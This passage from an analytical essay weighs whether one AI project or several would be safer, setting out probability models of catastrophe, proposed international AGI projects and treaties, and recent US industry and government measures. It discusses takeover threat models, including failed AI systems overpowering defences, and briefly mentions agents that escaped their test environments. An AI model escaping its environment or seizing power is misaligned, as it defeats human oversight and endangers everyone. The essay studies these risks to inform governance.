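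Bostrom concludes that very effective policing and strong global governance together would protect the world from most black balls. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors around the clock. This system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, since a harmful ideology that captured it might never let anyone demonstrate a better way.

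From the hypothesis he derives the powers to suppress acts that nearly everyone rejects and to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilisation. These powers are also narrower than general rule over the world. A body that held them could leave AI development to several projects and forbid only the dangerous parts.

### The cautious argument in full

People who prefer a single project out of caution rarely write out every step. The argument needs at least these premises:

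1. Catastrophe becomes more likely as more independent projects build the most advanced AI.
2. A single project would remove more of this risk than it would add through failures of its own.
3. The net reduction would be larger than the risk of catastrophe involved in setting up the monopoly.
4. Catastrophe is worse than anything else that a single project is likely to cause, including tyranny.
5. A cautious chooser picks the option that makes the worst outcome least likely.

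So a cautious chooser prefers one project.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. The claims about the number of projects, the single project's own failures and the danger of setting it up are empirical. Hobbes and Bostrom mostly argue that independent powers are dangerous. They give much less reason to think that a monopoly would be easy to reach, and Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky while its opponents have significant power. The argument needs separate evidence on whether such an attempt would lead to war.

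The claim that catastrophe is worse than tyranny is a value judgement, but it depends partly on how people would live under a tyrant. Some defenders of a monopoly expect advanced AI to make goods so cheap that even a very selfish ruler could give everyone on Earth an excellent life with a tiny fraction of the available resources. But the ruler would have to care about other people at least slightly, and no one could remove a ruler who didn't.

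The premise about the cautious chooser amounts to choosing the safety-first rule with a floor above catastrophe and below tyranny. Suppose many projects carry a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of tyranny, while one project carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of tyranny. With that floor, one project is much safer, because the chance of falling below the floor is 5% instead of 20%. If the chooser raises the floor above tyranny, the chance becomes 25% with one project and 22% with many, so an equally cautious person would choose many projects.

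### Ten projects with a 5% chance each

The simplest reason to expect danger from numbers is that each project is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each of n projects has an independent chance p of building a system that ruins the world. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With ten projects and a 5% chance each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

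| Number of projects | 1% risk each | 5% risk each | 20% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |

For ten projects to be as safe together as one project with a 5% risk, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.5%. This calculation leaves out competitive pressure and hostility. If rivalry makes developers careless, each project's risk also goes up.

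The 40% figure is correct only if the risks are independent. If all ten projects used the same training method, and it was either safe for all of them or safe for none, the total risk would be 5% regardless of the number of projects. The true risk is probably somewhere in between, since AI developers read much of the same research and hire each other's staff. If there is a 50% chance that a shared factor decides the outcome for all ten, and the risks are otherwise independent, the total risk is about 23%.

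So similarity between projects reduces the danger of having many of them, because closing nine out of ten similar projects adds little safety. Similarity between controllers, by contrast, weakened the case for averaging.

The formula also applies to repeated attempts by one organisation. A monopoly that builds ten generations of AI, each with an independent 5% risk, runs the same 40% risk as ten rivals that build one system each. To do better, it must build fewer systems or learn enough from each one to make the next safer. People who apply Bostrom's urn to AI usually hope that a single project would build systems rarely, study each one closely and use any safe one for safety research before building the next.

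### Attack and defence

The calculation assumes that one failed system can ruin everyone. That may well be true if there is only one project, because nobody else would have AI powerful enough to resist. If there are ten projects, the other nine may be able to stop the failed system.

Let a be the probability that a failed system overcomes everyone else's defences. The risk from n projects becomes

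P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − ap)^n.

If ten projects each still have a 5% chance of failure, the overall risk depends on how often the other projects can stop a failed system. The risk is 40% if they never can, 22% if they can half the time, and 4.9% if they can nine times out of ten. A single project whose failure nobody could stop would carry a 5% risk. Ten projects are therefore slightly safer than one if the others can stop a failed system nine times out of ten, but much more dangerous if they can stop it only half the time.

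Catastrophe may instead require several systems to fail at once and overwhelm the rest. With independent risks, the chance that at least two of the ten systems fail is 8.6%, and the chance that at least three fail is 1.2%. If three failures are necessary, ten independent projects are much safer than one. But if all ten share the same flaw, they fail together, no working system remains to contain the failure, and the risk is 5% again. Similarity between projects therefore reduces the risk when a single failure is fatal, but increases it when the other projects could have contained that failure.

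The value of *a* depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Hobbes was claiming that attack is easier when he said that the weakest can kill the strongest. Technology can change which is easier. As Bostrom recounts, strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, especially missiles on submarines. An easy way to track the submarines would have given the advantage back to the attacker.

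Those who expect advanced AI to favour attack often point to engineered diseases. Human beings are fragile, and defenders would have to protect everyone against every possible weapon, so one gap might be enough for an attacker to succeed. Deterrence works tolerably well among a few governments that want to survive, but it would be much less reliable among thousands of groups, some of them suicidal. Controls on materials have helped to limit nuclear weapons because uranium is hard to enrich, but they would do much less against a weapon made from common laboratory supplies. Releasing a dangerous AI system by mistake would also be irreversible, because nobody can recall it once copies have spread. On this view, a few governments must restrict the most capable systems whatever other defences they build.

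The opposing view is that AI systems could keep each other in check as people do. Societies survive despite having many criminals because most people cooperate and the police have more resources than any one offender. Similarly, a large majority of safe AI systems might detect a dangerous one and shut it down, provided that attack isn't much easier than defence. Being first also gives defenders time to repair software and stockpile medical supplies.

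Both views could be right about different periods. While AI systems are too weak to design weapons that could end civilisation, developers can survive a failure and learn from it. Once systems are strong enough, a single failure might end civilisation. The safest number of projects may therefore fall as AI becomes more capable. The repeated-chances argument depends on *a*, and nobody has a good estimate of it for systems that don't exist yet.

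### Whether drawing fewer balls is safer

Critics of the urn argument point out that good results can spread too. A developer that found a reliable way to make AI safe could share it with everyone. One that found strong evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking systems could alarm its competitors and regulators. A company that was careful and still made money would take away the others' excuse for being careless.

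The formula for repeated chances applies to discoveries as well as to disasters. If each of five projects has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable safety method, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, compared with 40% for a lone project. If everyone adopts the method in time, having more projects makes the world safer.

Supporters of fewer projects doubt that every developer would adopt a safety method. The method may be valuable commercial property, and few people may be able to check that it works. A three-month lead won't help much if attack is easier than defence and the next developer builds a dangerous system before adopting the method. Supporters also argue that a government that responds to the evidence by stopping the other developers is already exercising central control.

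Some of this is a disagreement about words. A regulator that decides who may train which systems centralizes control, but it can still allow several developers, none with a monopoly. The regulator could limit the number of dangerous attempts while letting more than one team look for safety methods. So the urn argument supports controlling the number of attempts more than it supports having a single project.

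The more ambitious strategy is to build one AI system that gains lasting power over everything else. It has to work the first time, because nobody will be able to correct that system if it has the wrong goals. Where many systems have similar power, developers can study one that goes wrong and build a better one. The methods that make today's language models reasonably well behaved came from years of trial and error with earlier models. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have designed those methods without a model to test. The single-system strategy also gives every developer a reason to hurry, because it implies that whoever finishes first will decide the future.

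A patient monopoly could also learn by trial and error, using systems too weak to escape its control. But it can't rely on anyone outside to contain a strong system that fails. The defences that stop a malicious AI from seizing power will also stop the well-intentioned one that some people hope will take charge, so good defences make a world with several AI powers more likely.

### Other ways out of destructive competition

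Bostrom's arguments support the premise that many powers are dangerous, but not the premise that one power would be less so. They show what a good singleton could do without showing that a singleton would be good. Bostrom notes that several things limit the damage when one state in a divided world goes wrong. Better-run rivals may overtake it, or other states may intervene. People can leave, new technology can come in from abroad, and the example of freer societies may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton has no outside world to provide these checks, although a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within it. In his paper on evolution, Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton could raise the risk of permanent worldwide oppression even while reducing other risks.

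In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what else could prevent an *evolutionary future*, defined as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an early example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

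A world government could prevent such an outcome by banning practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. Strong coordination between independent powers could do the same. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They monitored one another and needed no outside enforcer. States have also limited ozone-damaging chemicals without a world government.

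Coordinating on advanced AI would be harder than sharing fishing spots, because the parties have secrets and may break their promises. Assadi suggests that technology might help, for instance through cryptographic proofs that reveal only the facts relevant to a bargain, or large deposits that a state forfeits if it cheats. But technology can also help states cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly. The winning program could let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a state could have pretended to dismantle weapons that it had kept.

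A strong advantage for defence would also be enough to relieve competitive pressure, because groups that could protect themselves would not have to match their competitors. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life while farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

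Assadi puts these possibilities into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

It gives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that competition is certain to decide the future if all three safeguards are missing. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might fail to prevent such a future or might break up. The bound applies only to futures in which humanity doesn't die out first. As an illustration, if the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is their product, 21%. If better treaties reduce the chance of coordination failing from 0.6 to 0.3, the bound falls by half, to about 10%. Halving the chance that there is no world government would have the same effect.

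So someone can accept Bostrom's evolutionary argument without favouring a world government or a single project. The choice depends on how likely each option is to succeed and what new dangers it would bring. Assadi warns that moving towards world government increases the risk of worldwide tyranny, and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's point that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi suggests promoting coordination between states may be more promising. For AI, several governments could keep their own projects but agree on limits to what any of them may build, with inspections strict enough to catch a program like the contest winner's.

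## The proposals: one national project, one international project, or common limits on several

The three endgames that Altman described to OpenAI's staff cover most of the proposed designs. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported them, relying on two people who knew about the meeting, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). None of the three is company policy, but Infobae reports that OpenAI plans to decide within a year which one to promote.

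Under the inspection agency Altman favours, today's companies would still build AI and decide what to do with it. To prevent careless releases, the agency would check every powerful system before anyone, inside or outside those companies, could release it.

The merged research body would be the only developer. The News International describes a consortium that would supply its models to the participating nations, so those nations would presumably share control. Proponents hope that laboratories with no competitors would have no reason to release ever stronger systems without enough safety work. It's unclear what would happen to a laboratory that refused to join.

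In the endgame that Altman called terrible, there is one developer, and whoever runs that company is in practice the sole controller. Altman compared cutting rivals off from chips to melting everyone else's GPUs, the processors that train AI systems. He called this the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky mentioned burning all GPUs, but only as an illustration of an act drastic enough to stop other people from building a deadly AI. He now campaigns for an international ban. Altman said he included this endgame only to make the analysis complete, but it is the only one that needs nobody's agreement, so it could happen by default if one company's lead grew large enough.

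### A project run by one government

Altman's list doesn't include a project run by a single government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted one in "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would realise that no start-up could handle superintelligence. The leading laboratories would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps on terms like those of defence contractors. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and control would pass to the American chain of command.

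Aschenbrenner mainly wanted to keep China from stealing the technology or getting it first. He also thought a comfortable lead would give the project time for safety work that companies in a close race could not stop to do. Close allies would take part, and other countries would receive civilian benefits if they accepted limits on their own development.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies and priority access to supplies. It did not propose to stop any American company from building its own AI, so the plan would have added money to the race without creating a single project or a monopoly.

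In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks they are useful in one respect, because they draw attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and some members of Congress want to require more than one person's consent for a first strike. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. A government takeover would take control away from those executives, but it could give that control to the president unless Congress created new checks.

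Nationalisation returned to the debate in 2026, after Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer distinguishes outright government ownership from softer forms, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for the government to own half of the large AI companies. Trump administration officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking equity or a share of their profits.

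If a government took a half share in each of five companies, there would still be five developers, each with a reason to beat the others. The government would also have a say over all five. The stake would therefore do little to reduce racing, and it might give people worried about concentrated power a new concern. Its clearest benefit would be to spread the profits more widely.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) is more concerned about who controls AI. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich owners shouldn't hold while other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at stake. This is a strong objection to private control, since nobody elected the owners. It supports some kind of public control, but a licensing authority answerable to Congress could provide that as well as nationalization could.

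Thierer argues that competition is how people find out which ideas work, and that officials in a nationalised industry would have to choose the winning firms and techniques. He also fears that nationalisation would threaten free speech. He would address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument about innovation won't persuade people who want to slow AI down, because slower progress is part of what they hope to get from a monopoly. His argument about speech is harder to dismiss, because the government would own a technology that people increasingly use to find information.

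In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) responds to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who argued for nationalising parts of the industry. He would rather have the state set up protected environments for testing new tools and act as a referee, a role in which it would have to oversee its own work if it owned the main developer.

Some people who favour a merger would limit the project to *pre-training*, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and to testing the result for catastrophic dangers. More than five separate companies would then adapt and sell the models. Since the project couldn't sell anything itself, it couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so Western laboratories would no longer compete over the most dangerous step. It is unclear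 whether anyone could hold such a powerful organisation to this limited role.

### From the Baruch Plan to a CERN for AI

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work worldwide and license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to losing its veto. At the end of 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet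 Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The dispute over who should disarm first could easily recur with AI. The leading country won't want to hand over its best systems until inspectors can check everyone else, and the countries behind won't want inspectors in their data centres while the leader keeps its advantage.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would control it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrower systems. MAGIC is the clearest example of a single worldwide project. The three hoped it would prevent both a race and the release of AI that nobody could control.

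"CERN for AI" is a vaguer label. Many people who use it want only a large shared laboratory, often for safety research, which would add a developer without removing any. CERN itself, which European governments founded in 1954, has no monopoly on particle physics. Altman's version would replace the leading companies, so it is much closer to MAGIC than to the real CERN.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed recent plan for an international monopoly is in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by William MacAskill. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites under American leadership. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which contains the plan and several supporting notes, describes the central idea as giving other countries real influence over a few important decisions while the United States runs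 the project from day to day. MacAskill thinks this would make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All other countries, including China, could join later, and Taiwan could join under the name Chinese Taipei. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, which Forethought defines here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The members would own the resulting models.

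Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Countries and companies that joined later could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

With 52%, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. A list of major decisions would need two thirds of the votes:

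- which company develops the AI;
- what limits to put on the AI's own written principles, for instance to stop it from being loyal to one country or person;
- when to deploy a model, publish it or let private companies sell it;
- whom to exclude from membership and which countries are in good standing;
- how to enforce the treaty, and whether to amend it.

MacAskill's summary of the plan adds a second condition for these decisions, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but his draft treaty leaves it out. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds of the vote. Under the draft treaty, if countries buy all the available shares, it could get those points from later members and countries in good standing, even if all eight other founders voted against it. The second condition would require six of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block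 a major decision.

The United States would have an even larger majority at the start if unsold shares carried no votes. Only 77 of the 100 points would then count, and its 52 would be 67.5% of them, just over two thirds. The same would be true if companies bought all 23 remaining points, since companies can't vote.

| Who holds the 23% open to later buyers | US share of votes | Can the US decide major questions alone? |
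|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 52% | No |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 58.8% | No |
| Companies hold all of it, or nobody has bought any | 67.5% | Yes, under the draft treaty |

A negotiator from one of the smaller founders should therefore insist on the condition in the summary, because without it the two-thirds threshold does not guarantee that any other country has a say.

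The plan also includes physical checks. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could use. MacAskill admits that the US government might refuse this, and mentions an alternative in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own.

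The project would encrypt the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it, and divide them among the founders. One technique MacAskill suggests is Shamir's secret sharing, which relies on the number of points needed to determine a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and six determine a polynomial of degree five. If the secret key is a value on such a polynomial and each of the nine founders holds a different point, any six founders can recover the key, but five together learn nothing about it. This protects the weights in storage. To run the model, somebody has to reassemble them, and from then on safety depends on the people and machines in the data centre.

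Members would agree not to train any model outside the project using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (*FLOP*) in total without the project's approval. A data centre performing 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 116 days to reach this limit, which the project could change as algorithms improved. To get approval, a member would have to accept oversight showing that its model would not become able to automate much of AI research. The monopoly would therefore cover AI that can speed up AI research, and a member might still get permission to train a very large model for something else.

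Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to some of its models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would have to respect the training limit and not launch cyber attacks on members. A country that broke these rules would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy the most advanced chips.

MacAskill sees two main benefits. First, even a short monopoly would let the project slow down during an intelligence explosion, and he thinks being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Second, no country would control superintelligence alone, so it would be harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship and extend its rule to the rest of the world. This second benefit depends on the voting rules just described.

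The United States might agree because the other founders could share the costs, contribute researchers and guarantee its supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China or start a rival project. MacAskill grants that such threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they come to believe that superintelligence is close and that whoever lacks it could lose all power.

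The arrangement would be temporary, and the members would have to agree on a permanent treaty within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI. The plan doesn't describe what happens if the members can't agree. By the deadline, the United States might be far stronger than its partners and see little reason to renegotiate.

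MacAskill only tentatively prefers this plan to the alternatives, which he takes to be an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project under the United Nations. He worries that it would bring more bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power than regulated companies would. He has also become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, the first because a mild explosion leaves more time to correct mistakes.

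### Why only democracies would govern it

Forethought's note on AGI and world government gives further reasons for a coalition like this. It starts from a scenario in which a large intelligence explosion turns the first AGI project into a de facto world government. Forethought claims only that this scenario makes certain features more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that they are best overall.

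If the project might end up governing the world, it is better led by governments than by a company, because corporate boards were not designed to control political power. Several governments are better than one, because if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it. But the note also points out that a coalition is more likely than a single country to achieve world domination, since it would have more military power, fewer enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain.

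Forethought would limit the coalition to democracies. The United States probably wouldn't surrender enough power for a global democracy, and insisting on one might lead it to go ahead alone. In line with its work on moral diversity, Forethought also expects little extra benefit from including everyone, since going from hundreds of millions of people represented to all eight billion is only about a tenfold increase. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

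The comparison of numbers counts every citizen of a member country as having a say. In Intelsat for AGI, however, the founders' votes belong to nine governments, and one of those governments could win every ordinary vote. Citizens would have influence only as far as they could control their own government's decisions about the project, many of which would be secret. The survey is also only indirect evidence, because people's answers about strong leaders may not predict how their governments would use superintelligence.

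Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens or by raising children with robots. Giving each country one vote would be very unequal, because people in about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power as Americans. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could also become unfair as populations changed.

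Countries outside the coalition would have good reason to fear it. Forethought warns that they might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb data centres. Forethought therefore wants them to receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. The danger from a bid for monopoly would depend largely on whether they believed those promises.

### Several developers under the same limits

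Common limits would leave development to several companies or governments and forbid all of them to do the same dangerous things. The best argument for this approach is that stopping an AI system takes much less power than using one. Inspectors with a veto over training can be lazy, corrupt or unfair, but a veto won't give them an army. A bad inspector would still face several developers and the governments behind them. The head of a monopoly controls the AI itself, so if that person proves untrustworthy, nobody else has anything comparable to resist with.

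Inspectors could also compare developers. A company may claim that a safety test is impractical, but the claim is hard to believe if a competitor passes the test every month. With a single project, inspectors would have only its own experts to ask. Common limits require no merger, so governments could adopt them one at a time and drop any that did harm.

Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that competition between several laboratories is much less risky than having only one, because it makes a monopoly less likely. He would like developers to use each other's AI systems to check their own, and thinks that people who defend computer systems need wide access to AI. This mutual checking would work well alongside inspection.

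Naam goes further than most supporters of inspected limits, because he also favours *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Inspectors can examine such a model before its release but can't recall it afterwards. He says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. People who want a monopoly generally do believe this. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a single system can be, and better evidence on that question could bring the two sides closer.

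The limits need not slow all AI down. One of Forethought's supporting notes suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author had an international project in mind, but the same distinction would suit a treaty between rivals. He isn't sure that developers can separate the abilities in practice. A system that is good at programming and mathematics may also be good at AI research, even if nobody intended it.

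### How a halt could end

A stricter treaty could stop everyone at a fixed limit, but someone would then have to decide when to lift it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train any one model, signed by the NATO countries and China. Such a cap wouldn't stop progress completely, because algorithms and data would continue to improve.

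Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly covered what would happen if one country wanted to leave early. For AI, he recommends a fixed period of restraint and a new organisation, created at the start of that period, to work out when development can safely resume. He considers a simple expiry date easy to verify but risky, because developers who expected the limit to end could spend the last months preparing for a burst of activity.

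Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, the signatories would have time to respond before it finished building a data centre for them. The notice period might have to be shorter if construction became faster.

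Another way out of a halt is a single global project under close monitoring. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban developing superintelligence for 20 years. During the ban, an international laboratory could build larger models than anyone else was allowed to, within limits set by a separate safety commission. The participating states would control both bodies. Everyone else would remain under the stricter limits, so ending the halt would not start a new race.

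This order of events would make a monopoly easier to establish. Inspectors would already know where the large data centres were, and no country would have to give up a growing lead. But the plan would fail if the halt failed, and the laboratory could eventually become as dangerous as any other single project. The safety commission would also lose the chance to compare one advanced developer with another.

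Another note in Forethought's series suggests a much shorter first step, in which the United States would pause the most advanced AI development for one month when AI reaches agreed levels of ability. Other countries would meet during that month to draft treaties. Forethought calls this potentially feasible but is unsure whether the technical details or the enforcement would work. A month is very short for negotiations, although it may be about as long as a leading country would wait without firm promises from its rivals.

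### The limits that exist so far

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* quotes his call for developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for others. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call.

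The industry has not agreed on a pace. Huxiu reports that on 19 October Anthropic promised to produce a policy on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027, because AI that helps to automate research could make capabilities grow faster than safety rules. Altman agrees that the industry has too few workable ideas for a speed limit, but won't let OpenAI fall behind while waiting for everyone to agree. Financial commitments add to the pressure. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, and about 80% of this cannot be cancelled, according to Common Dreams. The same article argues that Congress should require licences, independent safety tests and liability before AI companies sell shares to the public.

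OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) in late 2026 or early 2027, modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. According to Infobae, Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Any industry regulator carries this risk, because rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow could gradually turn common limits into a cartel. The founders also disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to others.

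On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk took part, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, describes a one-page document with no penalties and no timeline. It sets no limit on how powerful a system may be or how quickly a company may build it.

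The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. It answers to President Trump and his chief of staff, and it launched with no budget or authority from Congress. One of the four officials, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. By mid-October the Force had started work with a 120-day deadline and told the laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

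Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can work if the government and others take part. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the department's task force will have duties that include prosecuting misuse and advising on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". This task force has no instruction to limit AI development.

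The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These measures might prevent a crisis, but they would not limit what either country could build.

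After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Altman's inspection agency and MacAskill's treaty would both need American participation more than any other country's, but the US government is not willing to propose either while this remains its policy.

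## Whether competition erodes safety and whether merging projects would stop it

As long as no government limits how fast AI advances, each developer decides how much progress to give up for safety. The case for a single project assumes that competition leads developers to give up too little. Formal models show when that should happen, and the record of 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of whether it does.

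### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

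A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's success as 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. (Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.) The teams are in identical positions, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins half the time.

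Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Either team's AI would succeed with probability s, so winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The cut therefore gains it εes/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level once the gain equals the cost:

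es/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.

If µ = 1.5 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.75 and the chance of a disaster is 25%. If both started at 0.9, a team that cut s by a small amount ε would gain 0.6ε and lose only 0.5ε, so both would cut. At 0.6, the gain would be 0.4ε for the same loss, so both would add precautions. Competition leaves both teams worse off by their own standards. With full precautions, each would have an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5, but in equilibrium each gets 0.375.

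With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss from a cut in safety is only ε/n, while the gain stays the same. Each team therefore chooses a safety level of µ/(en). Five teams would choose s = 0.3, which would give a 70% chance of disaster.

### What teams know about each other

When teams know their own capability but not their rivals', strong teams expect to win and can take precautions, while weak teams take more risks. When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, which is just low enough that the runner-up has no reason to lower its own safety to overtake it. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

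The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of a disaster when µ = 1.5:

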